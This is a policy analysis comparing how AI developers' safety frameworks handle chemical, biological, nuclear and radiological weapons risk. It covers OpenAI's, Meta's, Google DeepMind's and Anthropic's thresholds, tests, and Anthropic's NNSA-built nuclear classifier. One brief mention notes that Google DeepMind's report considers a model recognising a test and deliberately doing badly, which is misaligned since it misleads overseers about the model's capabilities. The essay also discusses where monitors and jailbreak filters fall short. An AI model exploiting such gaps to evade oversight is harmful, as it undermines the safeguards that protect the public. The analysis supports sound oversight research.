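But that protection depends on the biology rating. OpenAI has said that laboratory studies might change its conclusion about Astra. If a new trial showed that Astra gives novices little help with growing cells or assembling DNA, OpenAI could lower the rating for the whole category and might also remove the chemical safeguards, even though the trial involved no chemical weapons work.

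OpenAI publishes very little that would fill the gap. The deep research card's chapter on chemical and biological threats presents six tests, all on biology. OpenAI wrote that it had also run the chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, but did not report the score. Chemistry experts took part in an outside assessment for ChatGPT agent, but the assessment's stated subject was new biological threats. None of the ten tests in the biological and chemical section of the Astra card is about chemical weapons. In the same section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the headings of the parts on High and Critical mention only "biological capabilities".

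The clearest example is a specialized OpenAI model for the life sciences. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) assesses medicinal chemistry, the design of drug molecules, as one of the model's beneficial abilities. The eight tests it lists under biological and chemical risk all concern biology, with no separate test of whether the model could help with a chemical weapon.

### Whether biology looks worse because it has more tests

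A skeptic of the focus on biology could argue that developers find more danger there because they test for it more. The deep research card has six biology tests and two nuclear and radiological ones. The Astra card has ten biology tests, besides SecureBio's, and none for nuclear or radiological weapons. More tests give a model more chances to cross a threshold, and each alarming result gives developers a reason to commission more tests.

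That cycle continued in November 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new exploratory tests, including one on predicting which hypotheses an experiment will support and one on running a simulated laboratory. OpenAI based the prediction test on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Unlike nuclear weapons work, biology has many researchers who can share data like this.

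The objection is right that nobody can conclude from the published results that OpenAI's models are closer to dangerous help in biology than in nuclear work, because OpenAI has no nuclear score to compare with an expert threshold. But officials and OpenAI itself had already singled out biology as a concern in 2023, before these models existed, and much of the testing followed from that judgment.

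The best reply to the objection is therefore that a biological attack can be more severe. An infection that passes from person to person can keep killing long after the attack and far from where it happened. A hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic that kills a million people has the same expected toll, 1,000 deaths, as a chemical attack that is certain to kill 1,000. On those numbers, a developer should worry about a small chance that its model would help with the epidemic, even if the model is much better at chemistry.

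Contagion separates biological weapons more sharply from chemical and radiological weapons than from nuclear ones, since a single nuclear weapon can also kill a very large number of people. Only some biological weapons are contagious. OpenAI's estimate of millions of deaths belongs to its Critical level, which it has not applied to any model in biology. Models reached the High level because of their scores on tests of help with known threats. Some of those threats are contagious and could start an epidemic, but many are not.

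The potential severity of a biological attack can justify spending most of the testing budget on biology, but it isn't evidence of how much a model would help with weapons left out of the tests. A few nuclear or chemical tests would take little away from the biology work.

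## How Meta, Google DeepMind and other developers define the category

Meta left nuclear and radiological weapons out of its thresholds ten weeks before OpenAI did. Its Frontier AI Framework, published on February 3 (Meta, 2025), set thresholds only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind, by contrast, later expanded its threshold from biology alone in its 2024 framework to all four CBRN weapon types, and tested its models on each.

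### Meta's chemical and biological outcomes

Meta revised and renamed its framework on April 7, 2026. Under the new version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company starts from the harm it wants to prevent. It names a catastrophic outcome, describes "threat scenarios" that could lead to it, works out which abilities a model would need to contribute, and tests for those abilities. It lists three outcomes for chemical and biological weapons:

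1. People with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact. In one scenario, a small group gains enough scientific ability to complete complex laboratory work. In another, it makes an otherwise minor attack more harmful.
2. Highly skilled people obtain high-impact weapons comparable to known ones. The scenarios involve well-resourced groups.
3. Highly skilled people develop a high-impact biological weapon with new capabilities. This outcome does not include chemical weapons.

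Meta's summary of what changed in 2026 doesn't mention these outcomes, so the first version probably had a similar list.

Under Meta's second outcome, a model that helped trained scientists make an existing weapon could require safeguards. OpenAI's current thresholds mostly don't cover this danger, because OpenAI dropped its Medium level, which concerned experts and known threats, and its High threshold concerns novices.

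Meta has no fixed set of tests. It starts with sensitive tests meant to rule out a danger. If a model scores too well on them, Meta moves on to more realistic ones, such as uplift studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

In this category, Meta gives example figures for biological weapons but not for chemical weapons. On BioTIER, a set of test requests about biological weapons, a model above the Moderate level must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. The minimum falls to 40% when testers use common tricks for getting past refusals. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise them for riskier models.

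Meta's description of uplift studies could also hide gradual progress, because the control group in its glossary has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI.

### How Meta's criteria compare with OpenAI's

OpenAI has five criteria for tracking a risk, and it wrote in a footnote that Meta's 2025 framework had partly informed them. The current version of Meta's framework has four criteria, and a risk must meet all of them.

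| Criterion | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal path to the outcome, with at least one scenario that Meta can simulate. | There is a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. |
| Measurable | Not a separate criterion | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. |
| Severe | The effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. | Thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. |
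| Net new | People cannot cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker without general-purpose AI. | The same, but without frontier AI, and with 2021 as an example of the baseline. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the effects at once, or no feasible remedy exists. | The same |

The last two criteria are nearly identical in wording. Since OpenAI credited Meta, the shared wording presumably comes from Meta's 2025 version.

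In practice, both OpenAI and Meta can exclude a danger because they don't yet know how to measure it, so OpenAI's extra criterion makes less difference than it appears to in the table. Meta counts a risk as plausible only if it can simulate a scenario, which requires some way of testing for the risk. It also keeps some risks outside its thresholds because it considers the available tests too immature.

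Meta may have borrowed from OpenAI in return. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that some of its Research Categories need more "research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured". In 2026, Meta used the same ten words for risks it wants to investigate but has not set thresholds for. The companies clearly didn't write their rules in isolation, though they may have reached the same conclusion here independently.

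Meta and OpenAI differ more on severity. Meta's definition has no minimum number of deaths or dollar figure, so it doesn't clearly exclude a dirty bomb. Sandia's estimate of the damage from such a bomb, about $30 billion, is far below OpenAI's economic threshold. Under Meta's definition, people could argue either that contaminating a city district would be devastating and hard to reverse, or that cleanup makes it reversible. Meta's definition is harder to apply than OpenAI's figures but gives the company more freedom to respond to an unusual case.

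### Nuclear and radiological weapons in Meta's revision

Before 2026, Meta did not name nuclear or radiological weapons. That year, it added them to a list of "emerging" risks, but it still has no threshold for them.

Meta argues that "materials access is a strong bottleneck to nuclear risk", rather than the expert information a model could provide. OpenAI also argued from physical barriers, but added a point about classified knowledge. Meta's argument has the same weakness as OpenAI's because Meta considers state actors in its threat scenarios, and materials are much less of a bottleneck for them.

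Meta gives no separate reason for leaving out radiological weapons. Its sentence about materials refers only to nuclear risk.

The company has not committed to testing for either type. It says it will keep consulting experts on "whether and how" to run such evaluations, which implies that it had no regular ones in April 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, promised to develop such tests.

Meta describes another emerging risk, AI that controls physical machines, with a sample outcome, a scenario, the abilities a model would need, and an idea for a first test. In that test, a model would have to fly a simulated drone to a particular piece of furniture, and if it failed, Meta might rule out the danger for the time being. Meta offers nothing comparable for nuclear or radiological weapons, although a similar screening test for nuclear knowledge would be possible. OpenAI had used unclassified questions for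 that purpose since 2024.

A missing threshold matters more for a company that lets people download its models. Meta's framework allows such releases, and Meta acknowledges that people with a model's weights can change its behavior through further training. Meta plans to take these users into account when it tests safeguards for the risks that have thresholds. Someone could also train a model to stop refusing requests about nuclear weapons, but the thresholds don't require Meta to find out beforehand how much help the model could then give.

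Meta could also identify such a danger through the threat-modeling exercises it promises for models with new abilities, and it can add a risk that meets its four criteria. It also treats some "novel catastrophic risks" as Critical if it can't estimate their likelihood or severity. But that provision applies to a model that would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta has no scenario for nuclear weapons.

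For the risks that do have thresholds, the 2026 revision made the thresholds easier to reach and the consequences of reaching them milder. Previously, a model had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor. Now it only has to "substantially contribute", or be a material factor. For example, if a model could save a small group months of work on a chemical weapon, but two rival chatbots could do the same, the model might have passed under the old standard because the group had alternatives. Under the new standard, it could be rated High.

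Meta's framework used to prescribe "Do not release" for a model rated High and "Stop" for one rated Critical. Meta may now deploy either kind of model if it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to Moderate or lower. This makes a nuclear threshold easier to accept commercially, since reaching it would no longer automatically block a release. Meta would still have to pay for the tests and safeguards.

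### How Google DeepMind widened its category

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, but no CBRN category. Google DeepMind (2025) changed the biosecurity category to CBRN in version 2.0, issued the day after Meta published its framework. Version 3.0, from September 2025, defines the category as help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat.

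The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 2026), has "CBRN uplift level 1" as its main CBRN threshold. A model reaches this level if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm combines an attack's severity and likelihood. The company used the same definition when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

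This wording covers all four weapon types but doesn't weight them equally. The weight of each depends on the scenarios, which Google DeepMind does not describe in the framework. It also doesn't quantify "severe". Because the threshold concerns people with low to medium resources, it largely excludes help to a government's weapons program, the kind of nuclear assistance that physical barriers limit least.

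In version 3.1 of its safety framework, Google DeepMind added a lower "Tracked Capability Level" for CBRN attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe". The new level could matter a great deal for dirty bombs, which probably fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If a Google model created a material risk of such an attack, the company would have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before public release. Unlike for a model at the higher level, it would not have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind didn't mention dirty bombs when it introduced the new level, which also covers smaller chemical and biological attacks.

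Google DeepMind also allows itself to consider what other companies have released. It reasons that if a similarly capable public model has few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. This is sensible for a single release, but it makes Google DeepMind's standards depend partly on those of its rivals. If a rival that doesn't track nuclear assistance releases a model that provides a lot of it, Google DeepMind could conclude that its own model needs weaker nuclear safeguards than it would otherwise have required.

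### What Google DeepMind found in its Gemini tests

In Google DeepMind's 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the "alert threshold" for CBRN weapons, which the company sets somewhat below the main threshold to give itself time to respond. According to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), staff at first could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN uplift level 1, but further analysis satisfied them that it had not.

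The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold. It had done better than Deep Think on some biology questions, so the lower result does not mean it was less capable. Google DeepMind had changed its method in the meantime, from looking mainly at what a model could do to estimating the additional harm it might cause in the real world. The report doesn't identify which weapon type caused the earlier alert, so it can't be used to compare nuclear risk with biological risk.

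Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red-teaming, which is the most useful of the three for comparing weapon types. In the red-teaming, experts designed detailed scenarios and divided each into stages. For every stage, they had a short summary of the answer someone could get from the internet alone, and they tried to get a better one from the model. Outside groups then ran their own tests, with one exercise on chemical and biological weapons and a separate series on radiological and nuclear weapons.

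| Weapon type | Google DeepMind's red-teaming | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Minimal uplift, largely through saved time; answers lacked enough detail or correct sequences of steps | Possible time savings for trained users, but little benefit or even a hindrance for less trained ones |
| Chemical | Same as for biological | Same exercise and finding as for biological |
| Radiological | Same as for biological | "Moderate" potential for misuse, the second of four levels, for radiological and nuclear together |
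| Nuclear | Minimal uplift; answers generally accurate and actionable, but with little that was new compared with the web | Same series and finding as for radiological |

Nuclear weapons were the only one of the four types for which Google DeepMind called the model's answers both generally accurate and actionable. It still rated the uplift as minimal because the same information was available online.

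That conclusion depends on who is using the model. An expert who knows the literature gains little from a good summary of it, but a less experienced person may not know which sources to look for or trust. The censored reading list from the Nth Country Experiment suggests that selecting and organizing public sources can be valuable help. But people with low to medium resources would still lack fissile material, so there is good reason to expect little additional harm from them.

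The outside testers described the answers somewhat differently, as too incomplete and not actionable enough to provide significant uplift. Google DeepMind considered this consistent with its own results, since both assessments found limited uplift. They could have differed on whether the answers were actionable because of the tasks, or because the outside testers rated radiological and nuclear weapons together. Separate ratings would have helped, because a model might explain nuclear physics well and still be of little use to someone planning a dirty bomb.

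Google DeepMind had more evidence on biology. It published benchmark scores only for biology and chemistry, and the only controlled trial with human participants that it cited involved a biological task. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro among other models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, coordinated and partly funded it. The trial appears to be the laboratory trial with novices that Hong and colleagues published in 2026.

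For nuclear and radiological weapons, Google DeepMind relied on expert judgment, as OpenAI had for o1 and o3-mini. Its method was better in two respects. Its experts compared the model's answers with a written internet baseline, while OpenAI's had to make that comparison in their heads, and Google DeepMind described the nuclear and radiological results separately. But OpenAI published the number of conversations and how many received each rating, while Google DeepMind only summarized its red-teaming in words. Readers therefore can't tell how many conversations "minimal uplift" is based on or how often the experts disagreed.

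The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' tests, records that Google DeepMind's evaluations covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Google DeepMind kept the four-part category for its next generation of models. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has a CBRN chapter that assesses the model against both the main threshold and the new lower one. The chapter also covers outside testing and the possibility that a model recognizes a test and deliberately does badly on it.

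Google DeepMind goes further than OpenAI in measuring nuclear assistance, but its toughest safeguard tests appear to have concentrated on biology and chemistry. It evaluated the coverage of its safeguards for CBRN as a whole. However, its section on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, is headed "Chemical & Biological Harm", and there is no corresponding heading for nuclear or radiological weapons. A filter that reliably detects disguised questions about pathogens may be much worse at detecting disguised questions about reactors.

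### Other developers' wording

METR compared the published policies of twelve companies in December 2025. The companies fall into four groups. The table includes OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind for comparison.

| Weapon types covered | Companies | Position of nuclear and radiological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA | Part of a general CBRN risk area |
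| Biological and chemical | OpenAI, Meta, Naver | A Research Category at OpenAI; an "emerging" risk at Meta since April 2026; not part of Naver's example |
| Biological only | G42, Magic | Outside the listed risks |
| None of the four | Cohere | Outside the listed risks |

None of the twelve is from mainland China, so the comparison leaves out the makers of some of the most capable downloadable models. A developer's monitoring and account bans offer little protection with such models.

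The companies that cover all four CBRN weapon types include Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to AI models through their cloud businesses, and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Those that covered only biology were smaller, and a small developer may have good reason to focus on one weapon type if it can afford only a few specialists.

A policy that names all four types of CBRN weapons shows little about how a company tests for them. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes safeguards that include refusing requests that would lower the barriers to developing CBRN weapons. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published a month later, describes safety training with the same purpose and again names all four types.

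These statements describe what the models should refuse. They don't show whether xAI has ever measured how much its models could help with a nuclear or radiological weapon.

Even when two companies test the same weapon type, their results may not be comparable. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) that existing CBRN evaluations differ in the threats they cover and the baselines they use. They argue that developers and policymakers need to know whether a model materially improves a non-expert's ability to plan a serious attack, compared with public tools alone.

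The three largest frameworks discussed here do not all measure uplift against the same baseline. Suppose average scores on a radiological planning exercise were 30 with a search engine, 45 with last year's chatbots and 48 with a new model. Google DeepMind's baseline would give an uplift of 18 points, and OpenAI's would give roughly the same if it tested for this. A study with Meta's control group would give only three. One company might therefore report a substantial increase and another almost none for the same model on the same task.

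### Whether developers moved toward biology together

OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer that removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds. Meta had not included them but later listed them as a subject for research. By April 2026, the two companies held almost the same position, with thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and a promise to keep studying nuclear and radiological weapons.

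Google DeepMind and Anthropic belong in a different group. Google DeepMind added the other weapon types and then tested for them. Anthropic kept a CBRN threshold and worked with the US government on nuclear tests, as the next section describes. The CBRN label alone doesn't show whether xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA kept nuclear and radiological weapons in name only.

The wording of the frameworks doesn't indicate an industry-wide retreat from nuclear and radiological risk. Half of the companies in METR's comparison still covered all four types eight months after OpenAI's change, and Google DeepMind added a lower CBRN threshold a year after it. OpenAI's decision may have influenced Meta's later language, but Meta made its original choice before OpenAI did. The smaller companies' focus on biology isn't evidence that they followed OpenAI either, because they never had a nuclear threshold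 to remove.

There is better evidence that the developers share an emphasis on biology in testing. OpenAI uses biology results as the indicator for its whole biological and chemical category, Meta gives a biological example for its refusal standard, and Google DeepMind's trial with human participants was in biology. These companies had practical reasons to start with biology, but as a result a developer can keep a broad CBRN threshold and still know much more about the biological part than about the others.

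Google DeepMind's experience also weakens one of OpenAI's reasons for treating nuclear weapons differently. Google DeepMind and its outside testers assessed a particular model's nuclear assistance, compared it with what was on the web, and used the result in a release decision. OpenAI was probably right that nobody can study the danger fully without classified information, but it could run a similar assessment for each major model and publish the conclusion with its limitations while it waits for a fuller government evaluation.

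## Anthropic's CBRN thresholds and its nuclear testing with the US government

OpenAI argued that nobody could fully study nuclear risk without classified information. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced the same problem and had the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose staff already had that information, do the nuclear testing. Anthropic kept a threshold for all four CBRN weapon types throughout 2025, but removed nuclear and radiological weapons in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI did.

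### The thresholds in force in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, set two thresholds for CBRN weapons. A model would reach the lower one, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". It would reach CBRN-4 if it could substantially increase the "CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs".

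CBRN-4 was unusual because it covered governments, and technical advice could help a government more than a terrorist group. Google DeepMind's main threshold largely excludes governments. Anthropic added CBRN-4 on March 31, 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI dropped its nuclear threshold.

Anthropic's policy also treated uncertainty differently from OpenAI's. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it has or can build good tests for it. Before releasing a much more capable model, Anthropic had to make the case that the model was well below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. Taken literally, this rule meant that a nuclear risk nobody could measure would lead to stronger safeguards. In practice, the outcome depended on whether Anthropic accepted the NNSA's findings as sufficient evidence.

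### Why Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4

A model at CBRN-3 required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic first applied them in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but had not determined that it had.

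All the evidence Anthropic published for that decision concerned biology. The Claude Opus 4 system card describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and people who also had the model without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would increase it significantly.

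Anthropic considered 2.5 too close to 2.8 to be reassuring. With groups this small, a slightly different set of participants could have pushed the ratio above 2.8. If the control group had averaged 20%, for example, the ratio would have been 3.15. On the other hand, every participant made at least one critical error.

The other biology results were mixed too. On one of two long virology tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 83%, above the 80% that Anthropic took as a sign of ASL-3 capability. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, short of the 27 that would have concerned the company. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte found substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

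Anthropic ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and no specific chemical tests. It drew on the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute for chemical weapons, and on the NNSA for nuclear and radiological weapons. The system card's single paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk doesn't state what the NNSA found or whether the agency had tested Claude Opus 4 before its release. Unpublished NNSA results may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic's published explanation doesn't rely on them.

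The new safeguards also covered fewer threats than the threshold that triggered them. The most important were classifiers, AI systems that read conversations as they happen and block dangerous answers. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers were at first "focused exclusively on biological weapons" and that it was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. In a later post, Anthropic said the protections targeted certain CBRN tasks, but acknowledged that biological weapons had been a major initial focus.

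In May 2025, Claude Opus 4's ordinary refusal training and monitoring therefore applied to questions about nuclear weapons, but the new filter did not. Tighter security around the weights helped against every type of weapon, since anyone who stole the model would get all of its capabilities, but a threshold for biology alone would have led to the same security. OpenAI's threshold was narrower than Anthropic's, but the High safeguards it applied two months later covered both biological and chemical weapons, a broader range than Anthropic's safeguards covered at first.

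### How the NNSA tested Claude

Anthropic has given two starting dates for its work with the NNSA. The Claude Opus 4 system card dates the formal partnership to February 2024. In an August 2025 post about its nuclear classifier, Anthropic wrote that the partnership began "last April" and that NNSA staff had tested Claude for a year before work on the classifier started. The dates are consistent if the agreement came in February 2024 and testing began that April.

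NNSA staff did the red-teaming themselves, in what Anthropic called a secure environment. To protect sensitive nuclear information, the agency then gave Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", so the company could learn roughly how serious the risk was but not which answers had concerned the testers.

This arrangement avoided the main weakness of OpenAI's early nuclear tests, whose specialists had to work without classified information. An NNSA tester can tell whether a model's answer is wrong, correct but public, or close to classified information. If Claude worked out something classified from public sources, the testers would have the clearances and computers to handle it legally.

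When OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy, the department's NNSA had already been working with Anthropic for about ten months. The department was evidently willing to do this kind of work for a private company. The NNSA may not have had enough staff to test two companies' models, though, and OpenAI may have asked for an evaluation without saying so.

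OpenAI published its specialists' ratings and its models' scores from its tests, but Anthropic published no results from the NNSA's. Anthropic also didn't describe the kind of attacker the testers considered. This is a serious gap, because a model that is harmless in the hands of a terrorist group could still be useful to a government.

Anthropic's later actions are only limited evidence of the test results. The company went on releasing new models, which suggests that the NNSA had not reported an emergency. It also built a filter for nuclear conversations. The testers may have found something worth blocking, but Anthropic could also have built the filter as a precaution even if every result was reassuring.

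Some of this secrecy seems avoidable. The agency could probably confirm which models it had tested, when, for how many hours, and whether it considered the models' help significant for a small group or a state, without revealing anything about weapons. Outsiders still couldn't check the agency's judgment, but they would know it had made one and for which model.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the nuclear classifier

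*NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025) reports that Anthropic announced the nuclear classifier in the week before August 25, 2025. The classifier sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic and the NNSA had to build it without sharing their most useful material with each other, because the agency's knowledge was secret and the company's users had a right to privacy.

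They solved this in four steps:

1. The NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, some concerning and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
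4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the right labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms. It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

These figures also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning, if the classifier made no mistakes on harmless ones. All its errors would then have come from the 5.2% of concerning prompts it missed, and errors made up 3.8% of the whole test (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73). A set of 300 would have had about 219 concerning prompts and 81 harmless ones.

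The absence of false alarms on 81 harmless prompts is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that they are very rare. When an event happens zero times in *n* independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% confidence range for its true rate at about 3/*n*. Here that is 3/81, or about 3.7%, which is one false alarm in every 27 harmless prompts.

Even that range holds only if real conversations resemble the artificial ones. The NNSA supplied both the prompts and the list of warning signs, so the test partly measured whether the classifier had learned the agency's own idea of a suspicious conversation. A request disguised in a way that neither the NNSA nor Anthropic had thought of might be much harder to catch. If Anthropic reused some prompts after each round of adjustments, the final scores would also overstate the classifier's performance on new ones.

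### False alarms in 100,000 conversations

The false-alarm rate matters because very few people who discuss nuclear subjects with a chatbot are trying to build a bomb. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and ten are real attempts to get help with a weapon. At a detection rate of 94.8%, the classifier would flag nine or ten of those attempts. The table uses the expected number, 9.48, and shows how many harmless conversations the classifier would also flag.

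| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of all flags that are real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 9% |
| 1% | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.7% | About 3,700 | 0.3% |

All four rates are compatible with Anthropic's test. At the lowest rate, one employee could read every flagged conversation in an afternoon. At the highest, about 390 harmless conversations would be flagged for every real attempt. Reviewers who almost never find a real attempt may start to skim, and they would also be reading the chats of students, reactor engineers and historians.

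The 96% accuracy in Anthropic's announcement is also a poor guide to real use, because accuracy depends on how many of the conversations are concerning. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on these 100,000 conversations. In Anthropic's test, where most of the prompts were concerning, the same classifier would have been only about 27% accurate.

### How the classifier behaved in real traffic

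The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on real conversations. Events in the Middle East had brought nuclear weapons into the news, and the classifier flagged some users who were only discussing those events. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool that summarizes many flagged conversations together, which made it clear that these conversations were about current events.

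A second stage like this can make a mediocre false-alarm rate tolerable. In the example above, a 1% rate produces about 1,000 false alarms. If the second tool cleared 95% of them and kept every real attempt, staff would have about 60 conversations to read, nine or ten of them real. But the second stage can also clear a real attempt by mistake, especially when many other people are asking similar questions about the news.

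Anthropic offers little evidence that the classifier catches real threats. In its example, the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately alarming prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This was a fair blind test of whether the system worked outside the laboratory, but professional testers trying to provoke a model may be much easier to detect than a patient person hiding their intentions.

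Anthropic wrote that the classifier "still performed well" in real traffic, but gave no detection or false-alarm rate for that traffic. It also described the classifier as an experimental addition that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic", without giving the percentage. The share of all attempts that the classifier catches is its detection rate multiplied by the share of traffic it monitors. If it monitored one conversation in ten, it would catch only about one of the ten attempts in the example, even if it detected every attempt in the traffic it monitored.

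### Whether a chatbot filter reduces nuclear risk

Critics have doubted that filtering a chatbot addresses a real nuclear danger. Claude's training data presumably contained no nuclear secrets, so a filter mostly blocks information that is already public. Chatbots also cannot supply fissile material, and getting it is a terrorist group's main problem.

The point about secrets is weaker than it seems, because a model's answers might be sensitive even if every fact in them is public, as the Nth Country Experiment suggests. The NNSA, which knows what is secret, also thought the problem was worth more than a year of work.

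The point about material is harder to answer. A filter can do little to prevent a terrorist nuclear attack if what terrorists lack is material rather than advice. Governments could use technical help, but a government with a secret weapons program is unlikely to discuss it with an American company's monitored chatbot when it could download a model and run it on its own computers. The users who could benefit most from the model's help are therefore the least likely to encounter the filter.

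The classifier could still be useful for alerting investigators. They would want to know if someone asked Claude how to approach a corrupt guard at a nuclear site, even if that person had no chance of success. Whether the classifier would flag the question depends on the NNSA's list of warning signs, which Anthropic described as being about weapons development.

Dirty bombs may be a larger gap. Anthropic said the classifier detects conversations about nuclear weapons, and its test was meant to show that discussions of nuclear medicine and energy wouldn't be flagged. But radioactive material for a dirty bomb could come from a hospital or a factory, so someone planning an attack might ask much the same questions as a medical technician. The NNSA partnership covers radiological risks, but Anthropic hasn't published detection figures for them.

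The classifier was still probably worth building. The effort it takes is small compared with the harm it might help prevent, and it gave Anthropic some nuclear monitoring when OpenAI's published safeguards described none. It can't replace testing, because it detects suspicious conversations but doesn't measure how much Claude could help the people having them.

### Anthropic's removal of nuclear and radiological weapons

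Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced the CBRN thresholds with two for "chemical and/or biological weapons". Anthropic reworded the higher threshold in May, but it had not restored radiological and nuclear weapons when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

| Threshold | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
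|---|---|---|
| Lower | Helps people with basic technical backgrounds; all four weapon types | Helps the same people; chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Higher | Helps moderately resourced state programs; all four weapon types | Replaces rare experts for a well-resourced team; new chemical and biological weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 |

The new policy doesn't explain the change, as Williams and Freund pointed out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. They suggested that Anthropic may have come to see nuclear and radiological risks as unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Their article is mostly about a bigger change, Anthropic's decision to drop its implied promise to pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.

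Their suggestion is plausible for dirty bombs, which would probably kill few people. For nuclear weapons, a company could only doubt the likelihood, because the harm would plainly be catastrophic. A company that judged weapons by potential harm would also seem to have little reason to keep ordinary chemical weapons and drop nuclear ones.

Secrecy may be another reason, though nothing Anthropic has published confirms this. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic sets out the evidence for each threat it covers and tries to keep redactions to a minimum. A nuclear chapter would have had to rely on results that the NNSA shares only in outline. The policy allows redactions for national security, so this would have been only an inconvenience.

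Nuclear weapons could still come under a different threshold, for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic lists "weapons development" among its examples. But that threshold is much harder to reach than one for helping a state program, and Anthropic wrote that for now it would test only for the automation of AI research.

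In December 2025, METR's comparison listed Anthropic among six companies whose frameworks covered all four weapon types. Two months later, because of the removal, Anthropic's main policy no longer covered all four. Of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, only Google DeepMind still has a nuclear threshold in its main safety framework.

Anthropic says its separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and uses a tiered system to judge what its models can do. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates the framework to December 19, two months before the new policy. The company therefore still assesses nuclear risk for legal purposes but leaves it out of its voluntary thresholds.

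### What Anthropic published about nuclear risk in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 reports on its models follow the shorter list of biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, and in a later one it labeled its weapons threat models "CB", for chemical and biological. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes one threat model for known weapons and one for new ones. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. The August Risk Report covers autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

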